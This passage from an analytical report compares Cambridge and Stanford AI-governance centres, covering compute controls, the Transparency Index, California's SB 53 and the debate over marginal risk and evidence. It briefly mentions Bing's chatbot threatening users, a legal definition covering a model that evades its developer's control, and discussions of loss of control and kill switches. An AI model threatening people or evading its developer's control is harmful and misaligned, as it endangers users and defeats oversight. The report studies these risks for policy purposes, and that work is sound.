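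Chips are *detectable* because a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in one data centre that draws a lot of power. They are *excludable* because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent them, and a customer who is refused cannot download a copy. They are *quantifiable* because regulators can count them and measure how many operations they perform each second. The supply chain is *concentrated* in a few companies, which dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits.

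The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, shows how quantification works in practice. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a million seconds, so a cluster at the reporting limit could train a reportable model in just under 12 days at full speed. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum speed, but a regulator who knows the size of a cluster can still estimate what its owner could train in a given time.

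From these properties Sastry and colleagues derive three things that governments could do better, with four possible mechanisms for each.

| Capacity | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Visibility: knowing who is developing and using advanced AI | Estimates from public information; compulsory reports from developers and cloud companies; an international chip registry; monitoring of computing work in ways that protect privacy |
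| Allocation: influencing which systems get built, when and by whom | Favouring beneficial projects; spreading development across and within countries; changing the overall pace of progress; a joint international megaproject |
| Enforcement: making developers comply with rules | Physical limits on how chips connect; remote controls built into hardware; shared control over risky training runs; digital enforcement of norms |

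Under the registry, chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip might carry a unique identifier. Under shared control, an idea borrowed from nuclear weapons, several parties would have to consent before a developer could start a particularly risky training run. Some of the proposals were already in pilots when the report came out, while others still needed basic research.

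Sastry and colleagues are unusually frank about the drawbacks. Monitoring could expose personal data or commercial secrets, and a government database of who owns which chips would be an obvious target for spies. Licences for large amounts of compute could protect established companies from competition, an objection that carries some weight because the report has five OpenAI authors. Control over chips also gives a government power over anyone who needs them, which a bad government could abuse.

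The policy may also be ineffective. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to catch. Some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute. The executive order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that only helps with dangers somebody has anticipated. Export controls may also encourage China to make its own chips, which would weaken the bottleneck that makes control possible.

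The report recommends five guardrails. Governments should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, revisit the controls regularly, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards. The exemption for small users is sensible, but it will leave a growing gap in the controls because, as the report also observes, ordinary consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for the uses that the controls aim to prevent.

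The most important weakness seems to be that counting chips does not show how they are used. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that most AI compute goes to running finished models rather than training new ones. A registry could therefore show that a company has enough chips for a dangerous training run, but not that one is under way. Detecting a run requires workload monitoring, a problem Oxford's initiative has since taken up. The initiative lists the compute report among its publications because its director, Robert Trager, co-wrote it.

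The report describes possibilities without recommending any particular policy, and says that its authors differ significantly over which mechanisms would be desirable. Six weeks later, some of them restated the case with less reserve in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), whose title presents governing compute as a necessity.

### Teaching and the posts it created

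CSER's new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience is a one-year master's degree. In a 2024 advert, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, the University of Cambridge sought two people to lead what it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The university planned to admit the first students in October 2025 and had funding for the posts for an initial four years.

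The next advert was for an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, funded for three years and starting by September 2026. The University of Cambridge's page for the post listed the duties as designing and teaching modules, supervising and examining students, helping with admissions, and publishing original research. Applicants now needed evidence of excellence in teaching courses, whereas the 2024 advert had listed flexibility and range in teaching and experience of designing a curriculum. The university had also added disaster risk management to the likely areas of expertise, which already included international security and the breakdown of global systems. Neither advert named AI, although "future technological developments with transformative potential" presumably includes it.

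This changes who can get a job, since even an AI specialist would have to teach students who came to learn about pandemics, volcanoes and nuclear war. Teaching could also make the centre less dependent on funders. Students pay fees without specifying which risks their lecturers should research, so a successful course could fund work that no philanthropist or ministry has asked for. CSER has not reached that position yet, as its posts are funded for three or four years at a time.

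Other recent adverts are no more focused on AI. One was for a researcher on environmental catastrophic risk. Another, University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), was for a project, funded by the government through UK Research and Innovation, to give civil servants and the public better access to research. A third, University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), was for help with the MPhil.

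Connelly's departure was the most prominent of recent years. He left for Columbia University rather than a company or the government, although his new job there was vice dean for AI initiatives. Shahar Avin, CSER's author on the compute report, is still an assistant research professor at CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page. Sastry and colleagues note that companies' greater computing resources are one reason many AI and computer science professors take jobs in industry. A centre run by historians and political scientists is probably less likely to lose staff for this reason, since few of them need that much computing power.

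### The ERA fellowship

Cambridge also hosts frontier-risk research that the university does not run. ERA, formerly the Existential Risk Alliance, pays fellows to spend ten weeks in the city on a research project with a mentor. Its technical track covers dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability and methods of controlling AI systems. Its governance track covers regulation, company safety frameworks and international coordination, and a separate technical governance track includes compute monitoring and hardware-based verification.

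ERA lists the University of Cambridge, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that supply mentors. It also offers fellows contact with the university's research community. C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre, advertised the summer 2026 fellowship in a notice titled *ERA*. But ERA selects its own fellows and raises its own money, so fellows do not need a Cambridge department to approve their subjects.

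Most of the known money comes from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, which reproduces the funder's description, records a grant of $509,543 in March 2022 for a summer programme on existential risk. A further £661,720, described in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risks Alliance*, supported the fellowship under its new name and still covered existential risks in general. The next grant, listed as £611,738 in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance*, was specifically for reducing risks from advanced AI. The three grants total about $2.1m, roughly twice what the Future of Life Institute gave CSER in 2023.

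ERA therefore narrowed to AI while CSER stayed broad. It is unclear from the grant descriptions whether the funder asked for the change or ERA proposed it. A ten-week fellowship can change its subject from one summer to the next more easily than a centre with a master's course and staff who study other risks, such as volcanoes.

### Why CSER survived, and what happened to its AI questions

Teaching came too late to be the main reason CSER survived. Cambridge formed the institute nearly two years before the MPhil began. At most, the university had learned from CFI's successful courses that subjects of this kind could attract students.

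The host probably mattered more. Oxford's institute belonged to a single faculty and struggled to make senior appointments from outside philosophy, whereas CSER appointed a historian as director and then a political scientist, S.M. Amadae. She works on nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. CSER's breadth must also have helped, because it produced work that a university would readily recognise as scholarship. The 2022 work its funder singled out included papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, and the centre published in *Nature* and similar journals that year. CSER was also smaller, with a full-time team of fourteen by its own count, and so less likely to overwhelm its host.

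Those climate and volcano papers came out before the merger, so CSER was already broad. If anything, recent hiring may have diluted its work on AI by favouring teaching and other risks. CSER's breadth does raise some questions that a specialist AI centre might miss. Before becoming director, Amadae wrote with Avin about machine learning in nuclear weapons systems, which requires knowledge of both fields. Cambridge's clearest contribution to the eight questions used to compare the centres is on compute governance. The chip registry and workload monitoring would also help states verify agreements. The institute's launch plans included research on the misuse of generative AI, but neither they nor the two assistant-professor adverts mentioned model evaluations, liability or open model weights.

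## Stanford: measuring foundation models and advising California

Stanford's work on frontier AI grew out of testing and comparing models, whereas Cambridge's grew out of the study of existential risk. Stanford researchers were doing this testing before governments had much use for the results, and by 2025 some of them were advising California on how to regulate the most capable systems.

### Two centres and their funders

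The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) opened in 2019 and works across all seven of Stanford's schools. Its directors are the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and James Landay and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former provost. HAI holds that AI should extend what people can do rather than replace them. Its work ranges from robotics to maths teaching, and only a small part concerns severe risk.

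Stanford HAI's annual report for 2024-25 puts its income at $36.2m, more than four times what Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity spends in a year. Gifts and other income supplied $30.3m, endowment payouts $4.6m, and sponsored research, which usually comes with an agreed programme of work, only $1.4m. HAI also reports securing $22m through its industry programmes, so companies may well account for a large share of the gifts. But the accounts do not separate corporate from individual donors, and some of the $22m may belong to later years.

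The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), directed by the computer scientist Percy Liang, is the part of HAI that matters most for frontier policy. CRFM runs HELM, a public project that puts many models through the same tests, so outsiders don't have to rely on the tests each company chooses to publish. In 2024-25 it ran 78 language models through five sets of safety tests. CRFM researchers also helped write a framework for judging the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with existing tools. HAI does not list a separate budget for CRFM in its accounts.

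The Stanford Center for AI Safety is part of the School of Engineering and has no connection with the similarly named non-profit in San Francisco. HAI lists it as one of its own centres, while the Center describes HAI as an affiliated organisation. Two of the Center's three co-directors work in aeronautics and astronautics, and the third works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. These researchers have traditionally taken safety to mean showing that an aircraft or a driverless car will not crash.

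*Executive Overview* (2026), the Stanford Center for AI Safety's brochure for prospective corporate members, offers membership at $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. Members in the cheapest tier get invitations, a logo display and discounts on courses. Those in the middle tier can also recruit students and engage with one research theme, and those in the top tier get a second theme and named support for a researcher. The Center promises "direct influence on research direction", but also says that the programme's director allocates the money and that it shares all results of member-funded research with the public.

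The core members are Torc Robotics, which develops driverless lorries, and the consultancy Accenture. Other sponsors include Ford, Siemens, IBM, the federal National Science Foundation, the federal military research agency DARPA, and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which have also funded work at Oxford and Cambridge.

One of the Center's five research areas is the safety of foundation models, including alignment and unexpected capabilities. But of the 16 faculty affiliates listed in the brochure, only Steve Luby has an entry that mentions catastrophic risk. Luby is a professor of medicine who co-directs the separate Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The Center's members may have influenced its agenda, since a lorry company, for example, would naturally pay for research on vehicles that brake reliably. It is hard to say how much, because a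 centre run by aerospace engineers would probably have chosen similar problems anyway.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023, Liang and Rishi Bommasani, a CRFM researcher, published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index with colleagues from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. A company scores one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the ten companies in that edition scored between 12 and 54.

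The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is from December 2025. In it, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say they based the indicators on recent research, industry changes and experience with earlier editions, then had an advisory board and outside AI researchers review them. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse.

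Scoring took several months. Seven companies each filled in a report on their flagship model. The Index team compiled reports for six other companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude (Anthropic was one of the six). On average, for each company, the agent missed information that the human researchers found on eight indicators and found information they had missed on 13. People still had to check its findings because some looked relevant but were not.

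Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Finally, the companies could contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. A high score therefore partly reflects the time a company's staff spend on the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

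| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; public documents for six |

The paper's abstract gives the 2025 average as 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it as 41. Either way, the fall from 58 exaggerates the decline in openness. The team kept only nine of the original indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, and Stanford University (2025) cautioned about the new criteria when it announced the result. Four companies also entered for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

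There is better evidence of a decline in the companies' behaviour. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Some companies also withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with one of the highest scores, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The findings on risk are the most relevant to frontier policy. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. Eight described how they protect their models from theft. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities, so outsiders cannot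 tell how much a good result is due to the model having seen the questions before.

The Index measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns the point for disclosing risk thresholds even if those thresholds are reckless. IBM came first with a score of 95 for Granite, a family of fairly small models, one of which IBM says cost about $10m to build. The team scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five came in the middle of the ranking. A regulator worried about catastrophic risk would care much more about those five than about IBM.

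IBM also belongs to one of HAI's corporate programmes and sponsors the Center for AI Safety. These ties look awkward, but the team published its scores and the disclosures behind them, so critics can check whether IBM deserved its points.

### The California report

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. HSF Kramer's *California Passes Broad Safety and Transparency Law for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) attributes the veto to a backlash from technology companies. Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose a more workable alternative.

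The Governor of California (2025) named Li among the authors, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The three led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and founded an AI company, World Labs, so she was not a neutral choice.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. It describes its approach as "trust but verify": it accepts that companies know most about their own models, and recommends that the state make them reveal enough for others to check their claims. The report covers three kinds of risk: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic effects on society. It endorses no particular bill, but favours disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation, a system for reporting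 harmful incidents, and thresholds that lawmakers can revise as the technology changes.

This is close to what the Index already measured. Wan, Liang and Bommasani, three of the eight people who wrote the 2025 Index, also helped to write the California report, and the 2025 Index added indicators on incident reporting and whistleblowers. By choosing these experts, the governor had partly chosen transparency as the answer. But the group also consulted people who worried more about extreme risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung among the reviewers of its draft.

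Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The table compares it with the report's main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Makes large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks |
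| Outside evaluation | Makes large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but lets them use none |
| Incident reporting | Sends reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Revisable thresholds | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, adds duties for developers with revenue above $500m, and requires a yearly review |

Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) concludes that the Act "largely adopts" the group's recommendations, and HAI calls the report a reference point in the debate. The timing supports both claims. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, began 2025 with a narrower proposal on whistleblowers and public computing power, and added the main transparency duties in July, after the report came out. The report gave this compromise academic backing, but Wiener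 might have reached it without Stanford's help, because a disclosure bill was the obvious choice after his tougher bill had failed.

The Act departs from the report in two important ways, one of which is secrecy. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers submit. There are good reasons to keep descriptions of dangerous flaws confidential, but the exemption means that academics, including those who compile the Index, will not see some of the most useful information.

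The other is that the Act's safety duties centre on catastrophic risk and largely leave out the systemic harms in the report. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* gives the threshold as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage. That is far below mass death, the usual standard in research on catastrophic risk. The Act's definition also includes a model that evades its developer's control. A group led largely by people outside the existential-risk field therefore contributed to one of the first American laws to deal with loss of control.

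### Putting the Act into practice

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited public comments until 1 June 2026. It also held workshops with interested groups as part of its preparations.

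Rob Reich, a political philosopher and associate director of HAI, and Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who had reviewed the California report in draft, wrote a paper for those workshops. Stanford HAI's *Privacy, Safety, Security* dates it to 25 September 2026 and describes it as concrete recommendations to the department on implementing the transparency requirements. Their advice concerns how to make an existing disclosure law work, which is a separate question from whether California needs a stricter one.

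Crowell & Moring cite a forecast of about 30 models above the 10²⁶ threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If California keeps the threshold in its definitions unchanged, a law written for a handful of models will cover a great many. Raising it may leave out dangerous models trained with less computing power, as Sastry and colleagues warned. Setting the threshold well requires somebody to keep measuring models, as CRFM already does.

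### A small test of how a call selects topics

In April 2026, HAI and the Technology Policy Accelerator at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, invited proposals on AI and global policy. Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) announced three one-year awards of $100,000 each. Each team needed one technical leader and one from the social sciences or humanities.

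| Project | Technical lead | Social science lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that search satellite images and documents for signs of undeclared nuclear work | Mykel Kochenderfer, aeronautics | Amy Zegart, political science |
| An AI interviewer that compares public opinion on AI in the United States and China | Diyi Yang, computer science | Michael Tomz, political science |
| How an AI agent's country of origin affects its political work, tested on closed US-China trade cases | Sanmi Koyejo, computer science | Jennifer Pan, communication |

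All three technical leads belong to the Center for AI Safety, which Kochenderfer co-directs, but none of the projects examines whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe or how to prevent one. The first project comes closest to Oxford's research on how to check promises about AI, but it uses AI to check promises about nuclear weapons.

The wording of the call probably explains much of this. Its topic was the possibilities that AI presents for global policy experts, which encourages proposals for useful tools. The rule on joint leadership also had an effect, because a project needs something for a computer scientist to build and something for a political scientist to explain. All three winners have both. A purely technical study of deceptive behaviour in models would not have fitted, nor would a legal study of liability. The rule also changed the approach to a familiar topic, open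 model weights. Tomz and Yang will study what the public prefers, whereas most of the frontier-risk literature is about what open weights make possible for an attacker.

Three awards are limited evidence, and the announcement does not describe the unsuccessful proposals. Zegart, who spoke for the programme in the announcement, also leads one of the winning projects, so the organisers' own interests may have influenced the selection as well as the wording. The awards total less than 1 per cent of HAI's annual spending. Still, they show that researchers who work on safety in one centre will take up quite different subjects when another funder asks for them.

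### Questions Stanford's centres left alone

Of the eight questions used to compare the centres, Stanford has worked most on model evaluations and company safety practices. It has treated risk thresholds and computing power mainly as things companies should disclose. The Index records whether a developer has a threshold but does not specify where it should be set.

Stanford seems to have no work on verifying international agreements on AI. The topic does not appear among the research highlights in HAI's 2024-25 report, the Center for AI Safety's five research areas or the three grants of 2026. Liability receives little attention. The closest recent work is an HAI brief from August 2026 that proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy AI agents, so that an agent acts in its user's interest.

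Loss of control gets more attention, though mostly outside the main research programmes. The Center for AI Safety studies human oversight. In September 2026, HAI published a discussion in which Reich, Yang and the physicist Surya Ganguli considered self-improving AI systems and whether a kill switch would help. Most of the other recent work in HAI's safety listing concerns privacy, data brokers and chatbots.

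This evidence is weaker for Stanford than for a small centre such as Cambridge's. Annual reports and membership brochures show what an institution wants donors and companies to notice, and Stanford's professors can work on whatever they like without telling HAI. If the gap in verification is real, lack of money probably doesn't explain it. HAI has a large income, mostly from gifts, and could pay for a few researchers on the subject more easily than Cambridge could. Expertise and demand are more likely reasons, since CRFM's researchers specialise in testing models and California has no treaties to verify.

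## The dispute over marginal risk and evidence-based policy

Some of the Stanford researchers who measure foundation models, along with colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, want regulators to concentrate on marginal risk (what a model adds to existing dangers) and to adopt costly rules only when the evidence is good. Critics, including two researchers at MIT, reply that the most severe dangers are also the hardest to measure in advance, so a high standard of proof will tend to exclude them. The dispute affects what a centre studies, because researchers who accept the Stanford and Princeton position have good reason to run measurements, while those who reject it can also justify work on dangers that nobody has yet observed.

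### The six-step framework

The marginal-risk argument took shape in the debate over open model weights. A Stanford policy brief of December 2023 urged practitioners to judge open models against closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure for analysing any one kind of misuse:

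1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning whatever open models add to that risk after those defences have done their work.
5. Assess how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, since defences adapt too.
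6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing shows why the second and third steps matter. An open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a person, and spam filters catch many emails of both kinds. An analyst who shows only that the model can write the email has completed little more than the first step.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the procedure and found six of them incomplete. They judged the six insufficient on their own to demonstrate that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them wrong. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was one of the six, and its first author worked at both the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. Julian Hazell, who was at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the phishing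 study. Kapoor and colleagues worked at Princeton, Stanford, MIT, Georgetown and Berkeley, among other institutions, so the disagreement was partly between the older British centres and the American ones that took up the subject later.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps, they got different answers for different harms. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had such tools long before language models, defenders can use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person without Photoshop skills, and the software runs on a laptop.

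The second finding, which went against open image generators, makes it unlikely that the framework was designed to defend open models. The suspicion is reasonable, since the 25 authors included employees of Meta, which publishes model weights, and of GitHub and Hugging Face, which host other people's software and models.

Its limits are more serious, and Kapoor and colleagues state most of them. The framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Loss of control, one of the eight questions this report uses to compare the centres, therefore falls outside the best-known method for deciding which risks have supporting evidence.

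### A trial with 153 beginners

Evidence for the fourth step is hard to get. In the largest public attempt in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to test whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and none listed a university affiliation.

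The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the work. The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous questions. Assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

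Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial cannot support the conclusion that AI was no help, or even a hindrance, mainly because so few people finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the 6.6 per cent rate without AI, that is compatible with an AI-assisted rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

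Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate the internet group achieved, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, but only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Using this model, they estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true effect is probably between moderately reducing the chance of success and more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent.

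Other results also suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. However, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which were hard for beginners to notice.

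The trial also leaves out parts of the problem that the six-step framework includes. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are stages when suppliers or the police might stop a real attacker, so the trial probably makes an attack look easier than it is. But it may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models are now old. Policymakers worried about catastrophe are less interested in the average undergraduate than in the most capable and determined attacker, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

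Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, against about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The reported figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the difference in accuracy. A regulator relying on this result would conclude that AI makes beginners much more capable, while one relying on the laboratory trial would conclude that it barely helps. Both studies measure marginal risk against the same baseline, the internet without AI, so choosing between them requires a separate judgement about which task is a fair model of the threat.

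Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped to fund the laboratory trial, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and kept the assessors blind, so I doubt the funding affected the result much. But a policy centre staffed by lawyers and political scientists could not easily run such a trial, and if marginal risk becomes the standard of proof, the people who can produce that proof will often need the companies' money or models.

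### Rising baselines and small increments

Measuring each model against what is already available creates another problem, because what is available keeps improving. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model. Each would look harmless beside its predecessor and pass a test based only on that comparison, but together they would multiply the chance by about six.

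Better data would not easily solve this. By the standard formula, researchers would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth increase from the 6.6 per cent rate in the laboratory trial. Training 12,000 volunteers in virology to assess one model would be impractical and unwise.

There is a good argument for using the moving baseline to judge a single release, but it fails for a rule that covers every developer. If equally capable models are already free to download, blocking one more will do very little, so a developer or regulator is right to ask what that release adds. A rule that covers every developer changes the baseline itself. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little to what its rivals offer, even if the models together add substantial risk.

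Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with other baselines, including hypothetical ones. A fixed baseline, such as what a beginner could do with the internet before ChatGPT, would be better because it would capture the accumulation across models. The laboratory trial came close to this by blocking AI tools for its control group. Repeating it every few years with the same kind of control group would show how far the total had risen, even if the rise could not be attributed to any single model.

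Comparing only capabilities also misses part of what a release changes, and can make an open model that matches a closed one look as if it adds nothing. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Kapoor and colleagues list this among the distinctive properties of open models.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open models still lack the comparison that marginal-risk theory calls for, a systematic one against existing tools and closed models. It also warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, because users can later fine-tune a model and remove its protections. It proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluation and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier. This is a sensible approach,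 but it still treats matching the frontier as the safer case, however far the frontier has moved.

### A high standard of evidence and its critics

In 2024 seventeen academics extended the emphasis on evidence beyond open models to AI policy in general. The group included Bommasani, Liang and Li of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" measures only when the risks meet a high standard of evidence. They also asked for research on the marginal risk of AI in each area of concern.

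When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) as examples of a broad movement for evidence-based AI policy. Casper and Hadfield-Menell work at MIT's computer science laboratory, and Krueger works at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

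They accept that policy needs evidence but object that the available evidence is a biased sample, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what they can measure. A long run of success is also weak evidence against rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

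Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and ask readers to guess which quotations come from tobacco or climate sceptics and which from a recent letter about AI. The exercise is entertaining but proves less than they seem to think, because honest scientists routinely ask for more research in much the same words that tobacco companies used in bad faith.

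Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the seventeen authors, including Li and Liang, had ties to companies that future regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose them. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. This failure of disclosure was easy to avoid, but it does not show that the argument is wrong or that the authors would have argued differently without the ties.

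The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, whereas a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. Casper and colleagues concede that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules are how people find out whether substantive ones are necessary.

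This is the argument for evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce information about risk before governments set stricter duties. Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such policy, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on computing power and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had made at least partial progress on 14 of the 15, while Britain had achieved one, creating a government institute.

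The seventeen academics published a new version of their case in July 2025, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had worked with Li and Bommasani on the California report. The criticism seems to have had some effect. The new version cites Casper and colleagues, acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and lists the authors' commercial interests. Most importantly, it recommends that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

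| Subject | Casper and colleagues, February 2025 | The academics' new version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory risk assessments, both internal and independent | Incentives to test before release, with outside help |
| Disclosure | Registration, and documents on security, computing power and shutdown procedures | Compulsory disclosure of safety practices, especially to the public |
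| Harm after release | Regular monitoring reports and incident reports | More monitoring, with agreed standards for reporting incidents |
| Outside researchers | Companies must document any protection they offer | Legal protection for research in good faith |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and incentives | Not covered |
| Courts | Power to compare a company's documents with those of its peers | Not covered |

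The two columns differ little in practice, and a legislator could adopt most of both. The remaining disagreement is over substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models. The academics suggest "if-then" protocols, in which people agree in advance what evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether to expect catastrophe can sign the same protocol, as long as they all believe the evidence will arrive before the harm.

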